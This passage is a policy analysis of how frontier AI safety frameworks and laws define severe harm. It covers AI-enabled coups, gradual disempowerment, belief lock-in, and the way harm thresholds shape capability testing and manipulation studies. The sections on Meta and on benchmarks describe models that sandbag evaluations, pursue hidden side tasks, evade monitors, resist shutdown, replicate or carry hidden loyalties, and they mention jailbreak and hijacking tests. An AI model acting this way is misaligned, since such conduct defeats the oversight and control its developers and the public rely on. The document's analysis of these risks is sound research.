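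The Code has some protection against gradual drift. A signatory can skip outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model usually must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. A model that skipped part of the assessment arguably can't become the next reference, so small increases in benchmark scores shouldn't add up from one model to the next.

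A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Suppose another company has already published the model that lets 23 in 100 novices complete the task, and a developer wants to publish one that would let 20 in 100 do so. The new model looks dangerous compared with the original 5 percent, but withholding it would protect almost nobody and would deprive researchers of its benefits. A developer needs the fixed baseline to measure how dangerous the available models have become and a moving one to measure what this release would change, because a small marginal risk may justify the next release without making the overall danger acceptable.

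## Whether the definitions cover entrenched power and dependence

AI could leave people with no practical way to replace their government or do without a technology, even if nobody dies and nothing is destroyed. OpenAI's framework and the US state laws exclude most of this kind of harm, entrenchment, through their thresholds for deaths and financial damage. Almost every document is also hard to apply to harm that no single model causes. The wording on irreversibility is seldom the reason entrenchment is excluded.

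### Taking power with fewer people

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

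Suppose a general needs 5,000 soldiers to hold a capital city, and the plan fails if 1,000 of them refuse to leave their barracks. If 50 operators can do the same job with drones, he needs only 50 loyal people. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument is based on the past effects of such refusals and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

The same systems could then keep the winners in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, so they can't antagonize those people, their families or their hometowns too much. Automated forces would weaken that limit, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts.

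### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process that can happen without anyone plotting it. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of institutions needing people, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

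The economy shows how the second works. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labor for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the share of production that serves ordinary buyers. A company that kept its human staff on principle would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI.

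Governments depend on people for taxes as well as for soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Culture also depends on people, so an ideology that ruins its followers usually declines with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

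According to the argument, the change might be hard to undo because once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers pay for training, even before AI can do the job. If the AI then falls short, there may be no one trained to take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income, would make citizens depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. The state could then threaten to cut the payments, and citizens would have little to threaten in return.

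They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in how society uses its resources. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only the absolute form produces the deaths and losses that most of the legal definitions count.

The claim that people would lose influence is more convincing than the claim that they could never regain it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a state's need for its citizens' taxes can't be the only thing that keeps it accountable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If a society in decline could no longer build chip factories or keep data centers running, the process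 might stall while people could still reverse it.

### Many small harms before a collapse

Discussions of the worst AI risks usually focus on one event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in total. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no trigger is necessary, because institutions can keep running smoothly without serving people.

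Suppose that over ten years fake videos destroy trust in the news, most banks come to rely on the same two AI suppliers, and the government lays off the staff who knew the older systems. Then a cyberattack stops all payments, and nobody believes the emergency announcements. The country would have survived the same attack ten years earlier. Investigators would trace the disaster to the attack. A law that counts the damage from one incident might cover the attack, but not the earlier changes that made it so destructive.

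Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so a developer could accept the theory and still not know how much closer its next product would bring society to collapse.

### What researchers have measured

Most work on entrenchment consists of arguments and scenarios. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical model and some data on one narrow form of entrenchment, the "irreversible entrenchment" of a belief.

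In the model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes observations and consults an AI, which has learned what all the users believe and reports their combined estimate. The users treat this estimate as independent evidence, but it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the users again, now that they are more confident, and the cycle repeats.

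Whether errors fade or take over depends on this product:

*(number of users) × (the AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI)*

A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated certainty at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. If the product is 1 or less, everyone reaches the truth, but if it is more than 1, the group settles on a wrong answer and becomes increasingly certain of it.

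With 100 users and a trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product of the three numbers is 0.25, so old errors fade. With a trust of 0.2, the product is 4, and the weight of old opinions grows about fourfold each time they pass through the AI and back. New observations add evidence only at a steady rate, so they can't catch up.

The false belief is permanent in the model because users never realize that they are hearing their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people check facts and that AI systems have sources other than their users. They add that a large population doesn't automatically exceed the threshold, since people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

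The paper also describes simulations in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people discussing four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the group ended up near one extreme. In one case, opinions started out evenly balanced, around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and finished at about 0.9. But the simulated people never received new evidence from outside, which would normally break up a false consensus.

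The real-world data cover 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year through another website. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' ideas were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

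Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops. Even if the new versions caused them, a year of less varied conversation doesn't show that people have become unable to revise their beliefs. The study is better evidence that such a feedback loop could exist than that anyone is in one.

### Which clauses admit or block entrenchment

Earlier sections tested each definition against the case of a ruling group that nobody can remove. A definition can treat a sudden seizure of power differently from a gradual loss of influence, because only the seizure has culprits and a date.

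| Document | Sudden seizure of power | Gradual loss of influence | Clause that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Could qualify | Hard to fit | Meta must be able to simulate a scenario |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Only with very large losses of life or money | Not in its relative form | The severity figures, then measurability |
| Code of Practice | Open list | Open list, with more obstacles | The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities |
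| EU definition of a serious incident | If it infringes fundamental-rights law | Rarely | There must be an incident or malfunction |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Only the violence or property loss involved | No | A single incident and a fixed list of conduct |
| HUDERIA | Yes | Yes, as far as the system under assessment contributes | Assessors may consider "long-lasting effects" on institutions |

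A coup meets the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion more easily than a regime that consolidates power over years. People feel the effects of a coup the same day, so it counts as instantaneous and nobody has to predict whether the new rulers will last.

For Meta, the harder requirement is a scenario that it can simulate and that one of its models could "substantially contribute" to. If ten companies' models each took over a tenth of a country's civil service, each company could truthfully claim that its own model changed little. Meta does plan to publish a description of how its models should behave, including a "lack of coercive power-seeking behavior", and to test them against it. But that phrase most naturally describes a model that seeks power for itself, which wouldn't include a model that faithfully obeyed a dictator.

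OpenAI's severity figures exclude the relative form of disempowerment, just as they exclude the ruling group. The absolute form could eventually cause thousands of deaths, but a company that waited until it could foresee those deaths might act long after people had lost the means to change course. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, however, states that systemic risk "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, which leaves room for other risks.

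The Code of Practice includes concentration of power among the examples that companies that sign it must draw upon, and some of its less noticed provisions also suit gradual harm. It lists the number of users, the vulnerability of the social environment, and interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk. Signatories also gather information that isn't tied to one model, such as market analyses and forecasts of general trends. But the risks they finally identify must be ones "stemming from the model", and the glossary groups together different versions of a model, not the models of competing companies.

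The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities makes dependence as hard to cover as surveillance, because a tax office could replace its clerks with a cheap, older model and come to depend on it.

The Code makes loss of control a compulsory risk category, but on a literal reading that category doesn't cover extreme dependence. If a tax office can't collect taxes without its AI, officials have no real choice about using it, yet they haven't literally lost control because they can still switch it off at any time. The International AI Safety Report's chapter on loss of control explicitly excludes this passive kind of loss of control.

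Belief lock-in does not fit the Code's compulsory risk of harmful manipulation, which covers "strategic distortion" of beliefs by targeting people. Nobody in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe has a strategy or a target. A company would have to cover belief lock-in under the open list instead, perhaps as a risk to democratic processes.

Under the EU's reporting rules, a government's inability to do without an AI system doesn't count as a "disruption" while the system works. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which would include many that a coup would rely on.

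California's definition covers violence only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control. It could therefore exclude a coup by military machines that follow a general's every order. A coup by machines with a hidden loyalty might be covered, because they would be evading the control of the army using them. In either case, the casualties or property damage would also have to reach the law's thresholds. A bloodless coup wouldn't qualify, and the single-incident rule excludes gradual loss of influence.

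The International AI Safety Report treats dependence as a risk in its own right. The 2026 edition's chapter on human autonomy discusses how relying on AI may weaken people's critical thinking and lead them to accept its output without checking. One study it cites found that doctors became worse at spotting tumors unaided after several months of working with AI. The 2025 edition's section on market concentration warned that if many organizations rely on a few models, one flaw could affect them all at once. The 2026 edition is narrower in scope and has no separate section on that subject. Both discussions are more about everyday dependence than about entrenched power, such as a government that nobody can remove.

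### The argument for including political and institutional harm

The best reason to include entrenchment is that it disables the remedies that justify leaving out other slow harms. The Frontier Model Forum trusts ordinary risk management to handle harms that people can notice and correct. That works when someone can complain and someone else has to respond. A court can order a ruler to leave office, but police officers have to carry out the order. Voters can remove a bad government only if it holds elections and accepts the result. A customer can leave a bad supplier only if another supplier exists and the customer's staff can still do the work during the switch.

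These remedies also protect people against other harms. If a factory poisons a river, the residents can sue, protest or vote for stricter rules. If their government no longer answers to courts, protesters or voters, they have no remedy against that factory or the next one. A definition that counts only the poisoned residents leaves out the loss of these remedies, even though that loss makes further poisonings likely.

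Persuasion can also leave an available remedy unused. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concedes that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason not to include that harm. But he objects that people might never try to undo the effects of a very persuasive AI, because it would have persuaded them not to. This argument depends on how persuasive AI can become.

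### The arguments against, and what each would change

Some of the objections to including entrenchment concern what the definitions should cover, while others concern who should act on them.

The causes of gradual harm are spread across society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and finds no single agent or defining event behind it. Managing it would therefore have to happen largely "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. If one developer held back its model, employers would buy a competitor's. This is a good reason not to hold developers solely responsible, but having many causes does not make the harm smaller. The argument is also much weaker for coups, because a hidden loyalty is in a particular model, and that model's developer is best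 placed to look for it.

There is no agreed test for entrenched power or dependence. Kulveit and colleagues say that many institutions have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They propose tracking labor's share of the economy, AI's share, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. These are statistics about a country, so no developer could obtain them by testing a model. They are also ambiguous, since labor's share could fall because people chose to retire on their investments.

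This objection applies at least to definitions that require a risk to be measurable, as OpenAI's does. But the Code does not require this for risks on its open list, so the lack of a test is a reason to avoid numerical thresholds for entrenchment, not to leave it out of every document.

A further objection is that AI companies shouldn't judge politics. A government that postpones an election during a war may be protecting voters or clinging to power, and a software company has no special authority to decide which. Companies also have a conflict of interest, since one that supplies most of a country's public services is unlikely to list its own market position as a dangerous concentration of power. Regulators could reduce both problems by asking narrower questions, such as whether people can still appeal, vote or change suppliers. Answering these doesn't require judging a government's policies.

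*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the best case for handling slow harms outside developers' frameworks. Kapoor and his coauthors expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so controls on individual models can't be the main defense. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, which gives societies time to adapt. They consider resilience the most neglected defense and want it to become central. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

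Resilience suits the tax office much better than a model evaluation would. The office could keep some trained staff, store its records in a form that other suppliers can read, and practice working without the AI, none of which a developer's laboratory test would achieve. But resilience relies on institutions that still answer to people, and entrenchment would weaken those institutions. Slow change also helps only if someone uses the time. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks.

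Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat existing organizations and professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. A careless definition of entrenchment could make the same mistake by treating every lasting change as a harm, when many are welcome. Cities could hardly give up electricity, for example, but few people would call that dependence a harm. Sunstein's objection to the word "irreversible" applies here too, so the definition has to name what people lose, such as the ability to remove those who govern or to refuse a service without losing their livelihood.

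With that limit, lawmakers could include political harm in a definition without asking developers to prevent all of it. Developers could check their models for hidden loyalties, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, and report who has access to their most capable systems. Governments could take responsibility for limiting dependence, for example by requiring each essential agency to show every year that it can run for a week without its AI supplier.

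## How the wording decides which capabilities are tested

A definition of harm can remove a whole subject from a company's tests, but it barely affects how the company tests the remaining subjects. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category partly because it judged the risk "potentially irremediable". In most other recent changes at OpenAI, Google and Meta, severity figures, new laws and the availability of good tests seem to have mattered more.

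### From a definition to a test

Meta publishes enough detail to follow a single harm from the definition to the test. For cyberattacks, the path has five steps:

1. Meta's four criteria limit the outcomes it considers to catastrophic ones that are, among other things, instantaneous or irremediable.
2. One such outcome is that AI makes it much cheaper or easier to carry out a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss.
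3. In the threat scenario, an AI system helps someone break into a network with typical defenses, for example to demand a ransom.
4. To help, the model would need certain capabilities, such as planning an intrusion and carrying it out without setting off alarms.
5. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise the testers move on to harder tasks, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network.

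The criteria affect only the choice of outcome. The word "irremediable" does not imply the 75 percent figure. Meta could delete that word without changing this test, because the victims of such an attack feel it immediately.

OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it sets beforehand. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. An internal group then judges all the evidence together. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so two companies could adopt the same definition and still test their models very differently.

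A threshold can also matter before anyone is sure that a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra. As a precaution, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

The available tests can also influence which harms a framework covers. OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, so the lack of a good test can keep a harm off its list. Because OpenAI wrote measurability into its criteria, it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of measurability.

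### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

When OpenAI introduced its five criteria, it also rearranged the capabilities it tracked.

| Capability | Earlier status | Status since April 2025 | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | It does not fit the criteria, and many of the challenges need solutions across society |
| Self-improvement | Tracked as part of "Model Autonomy" | Tracked separately | The risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
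| Autonomous replication | Tracked as part of "Model Autonomy" | Research Category | The threat models are not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research Category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings |

OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The first phrase points to the severity figures, such as thousands of deaths, while the second could refer to any of the five criteria. OpenAI did not say that persuasion failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" test.

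Persuasion may sometimes cause enough harm to reach those figures. If an AI-run campaign talked 5 million people out of a vaccine that would have saved one in every thousand of them, 5,000 people would die, a severe and irremediable harm. OpenAI could still argue that campaigners can already do this without AI, or that no test of persuasiveness closely tracks such deaths. A campaign that swings an election differs because it may kill nobody and voters may be able to reverse the result.

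The wording does seem to have mattered for self-improvement. Nobody would feel a rapid acceleration in AI research as harm on the day it began, so this risk would not clearly have qualified if the last criterion had covered only instantaneous harm. OpenAI also had a practical reason to separate self-improvement from the other parts of "Model Autonomy", since it uses different tests for self-improvement.

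At the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security. A model reaches that threshold when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. For cybersecurity, High also requires safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. So at this level OpenAI requires less for a risk it calls potentially irremediable than for cyberattacks, whose damage people can often repair. This difference makes more sense if High is an early warning, as OpenAI intends. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

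The other two changes show that irremediable harm isn't enough to make a capability a Tracked Category. A nuclear explosion is severe, and it would meet the last criterion on two counts because it is both instantaneous and irremediable. But OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to a Research Category, citing classified information and the difficulty of obtaining materials. It still tests whether its models refuse to help with nuclear weapons. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources, could also be very hard to undo, but OpenAI plans to wait until the research matures before making it a Tracked Category.

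Critics objected mainly to what the new framework left out. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes key risk areas as "downgraded and excluded" and warns that OpenAI's own list of changes is incomplete. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or either instantaneous or irremediable. They also point out that OpenAI rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion and released it.

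In its defense, OpenAI says it handles persuasion outside the framework. It prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports labels that show where online content came from. These measures address much of the worry about propaganda, but they don't show how persuasive a new model is before its release. OpenAI says it still studies this, but the framework no longer sets a level of persuasiveness that would require delaying a release.

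### Lower figures with the same thresholds

A year later, OpenAI had to adopt much lower severity figures, and comparing the two sets shows how much the figures matter. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published on May 28, explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach. It serves as both OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

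OpenAI's definition of systemic risks includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. California uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries. Because OpenAI uses the word "including", its omission of serious injuries may not be significant.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
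|---|---|---|
| Human harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 deaths |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Help for novices with known biological threats | High | Tier 2, in nearly the same words |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but with no defined tiers |
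| Loss of control, apart from self-improvement | Research Categories | Three exploratory tiers |

The financial figure fell by a factor of at least one hundred, yet the main thresholds for biology and cybersecurity stayed almost the same. OpenAI added a Tier 1 for models that offer little or modest help, but it did not lower the level at which a model counts as giving novices meaningful help. The lower figures could have brought weaker models into scope, because an attack that kills 60 people usually takes less skill than one that kills 6,000.

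The list of subjects changed. Manipulation returned, though in a separate document, and loss of control gained levels. One example in the top level is a model that can gather resources and expand while people try to stop it. This resembles autonomous replication, which OpenAI had moved to its Research Categories.

The new categories follow the law closely. OpenAI's description of loss of control combines the Code's phrase about being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model with California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. The lists in the two legal texts seem to have influenced these categories more than the severity figures did.

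### Two ways to handle manipulation

The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation whether or not its effects are permanent. Signing is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act.

Google added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines it as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The change must happen through people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale.

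Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It acknowledges that manipulation tends to do harm more slowly than other misuse, and that society has ways to defend itself. Both points would count toward excluding manipulation under OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. Google uses them only to argue against very costly protection for the model's weights, and it recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for its biological and cyber thresholds.

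Google has also shown that developers can test for manipulation before a release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' views on a topic and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group used no AI, one talked to a model that had a persuasive goal but was not explicitly told to manipulate, and one talked to a model that was explicitly told to manipulate. They then measured changes in beliefs and in behavior, such as choices in a simulated investment task.

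The models used the most manipulative tactics when the researchers told them to. They were least effective on health, where the studies included preferences for dietary supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a developer can't test manipulation on one topic and assume that the result applies to others.

King warns that behavior in these laboratory studies may not predict behavior in the real world. Applying Google's threshold to the results also takes a good deal of judgment. A study can show that a model changed which supplement people preferred, but somebody still has to decide whether the same ability could cause harm on a severe scale.

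OpenAI's approach to manipulation is less developed, and the company calls it exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three specified risks, but says it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

OpenAI and Google disagree partly because they use different threat models. OpenAI describes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A campaign involves many accounts and a particular audience, so a company that monitors how people use its model may notice patterns that no test of the model could show. Google describes what happens to a person during a conversation, which researchers can study with volunteers.

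Monitoring can only detect a campaign after someone has started to prepare it, and it does not work for copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. It might also miss an attempt to influence one finance minister, because a long conversation could look ordinary. The Code covers influence on people who make high-stakes decisions as well as on large populations, so a plan built around campaigns addresses only part of the risk.

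OpenAI's approach may also be hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable risk levels, because the exception to that requirement doesn't cover manipulation or the other specified risks. However, OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the full version for the AI Office may contain more. So far, the legal duty has led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, but not to publish a threshold for it.

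### What companies and outsiders have tested

Google's manipulation threshold led to tests of a released model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among its four main risk domains, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. According to King, Google bases its manipulation tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the methods from the human studies.

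xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) illustrates a different kind of test for agents. xAI measured how often its model completed malicious tasks, with and without prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It also measured how often attackers could divert the model from its assigned job, for example to send private data to them. These tests concern people misusing or hijacking a model. They don't show whether the model would seek power or copy itself on its own initiative.

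Having a threshold for manipulation doesn't guarantee that a company's models will refuse to manipulate. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked several companies' models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Yet Google had a manipulation threshold, while OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

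This is decent evidence for OpenAI's claim that other policies can reduce the risk. But Kowal and colleagues measured whether a model would try to persuade people, not whether it would succeed. A model that refuses every such request could still be very persuasive once someone removed its safeguards. Google's threshold is about that ability, and Google tests safeguards on topics such as terrorism separately.

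### Meta's new domain and its old criteria

Meta added loss of control to its framework on April 7, 2026. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion allows the framework to include a harm that would arrive "eventually", but it has been in the framework since 2025, when Meta did not cover loss of control. The wording therefore can't explain why Meta added the subject when it did.

Within the new domain, Meta chose to test for the loss of its ability to evaluate or monitor a model because it had "more mature, measurable threat models" for those outcomes. The first round of tests asks, for example, whether a model can:

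- complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- change its performance deliberately when it is being evaluated
- work on a hidden side task without doing much worse at its main one

If a model passes any of these tests, it faces harder ones, including a test of whether it can get past a monitoring system unnoticed. Meta also looks at what the model tends to do. Its example of an acceptable result is a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 percent on a test of misaligned behavior in agents.

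Meta left out losing the ability to contain a model because the available tests were too immature. Yet that outcome includes a model stealing its own weights or replicating itself, which may be among the hardest losses of control to reverse. As in OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons, the lack of a suitable test mattered more than how permanent the harm might be.

SB 53 probably influenced the revision as well. The law lists a model evading control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and Meta's new text resembles the statute in several places. Meta counts a model as "Frontier AI" if training used at least 10^26 operations, close to California's threshold, and its whistleblower policy uses the phrase "specific and substantial danger". Meta also has no domain for manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

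### How much do public tests and frameworks cover?

Two studies from 2025 tried to count the gaps. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six benchmarks (standard test sets) with 194,955 questions in total. They used a language model to label which capabilities or tendencies on the Code's list, if any, each question tested. They compared the model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

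| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Tendency to seek power or resist changes to its goals | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels by systemic risk and put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2 percent. That figure is misleading because fewer than 0.4 percent of the questions behind it test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. Most are about falsehoods and bias, and many are exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a falsehood, even though a factual mistake, such as the wrong date for a battle, isn't manipulation. The total may also count some questions more than once, because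 a question can have several labels.

The zeros apply only to the six general benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues chose, mostly ones that large developers report publicly. The study left out specialized and confidential evaluations. The result shows that those six benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the Code by themselves, but OpenAI and Meta both do test for automated AI research in other evaluations. All six benchmarks predate the final Code, so its wording can't have shaped them.

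Newer benchmarks have started to fill the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found six that focus mainly on autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) builds on work such as Bench-2-CoP with a public website that groups benchmark results by systemic risk. Users can see which benchmarks each score uses and change how the site combines them, so they could spot a figure like the 88.2 percent.

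*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that many evaluations don't clearly define the property they are supposed to measure, and that many safety scores largely reflect a model's general capability. More benchmarks with the same problems won't help much. Models may also perform badly on purpose to pass a safety test.

Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks from the research literature. OpenAI prioritizes evaluation in three of these categories and research in another three. The framework doesn't call for evaluations in the other 18, which include surveillance, the centralization of power and the loss of human agency, though OpenAI may still run them.

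The count of three out of 24 sounds worse than it is, because it gives exposure to toxic content the same weight as weapons that cause mass harm and covers only one of OpenAI's policies. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, deception and several other problems outside the priority list. The count also doesn't show which criterion excluded a category, and many would fail on severity alone.

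They also argue that the framework requests evaluations without requiring them, even for the three priority categories, because OpenAI's chief executive can make decisions without the internal safety group. The board can reverse those decisions.

### Other explanations for the choices

Whether a capability can be measured explains more of these choices than any other factor. It explains how OpenAI treated nuclear weapons and replication, and which kinds of loss of control Meta tests for. It is a less convincing explanation for persuasion, because OpenAI had already been rating its models on persuasion and Google has since run large studies of it. OpenAI could reply that its criterion requires tests that closely track severe harm, which opinion surveys and simulated investments do not.

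Legal duty is the best explanation for why manipulation returned to OpenAI's list, and it may also have influenced Google. In the update that introduced Google's manipulation threshold, Flynn and colleagues discuss models that interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" the models' operations. The Code's definition of loss of control uses the same three verbs. But Flynn and colleagues say the manipulation threshold grew out of Google's own research, and similar timing doesn't prove that the Code caused the change.

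The influence of commercial interest is harder to assess because companies don't publish their commercial reasoning. A limit on persuasiveness could delay many ordinary products, since a good tutor or sales assistant has to be persuasive. Coggins and colleagues suggest that developers may write frameworks partly to avoid outside regulation. Yet Google adopted a manipulation threshold despite having similar commercial reasons to avoid one, and OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which could be very valuable to it. Commercial pressure might affect how strict the safeguards are more than it affects which subjects the frameworks list.

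Expertise could explain some of the difference between Google and OpenAI. Running nine studies in three countries also takes specialists in human behavior, not just people who can build models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google was already developing new manipulation evaluations in September 2025. This explanation should weaken over time, because Google has published the materials other researchers need to run similar studies. If others use them successfully and OpenAI still has no tested threshold for manipulation, a lack of expertise will no longer be a good reason.
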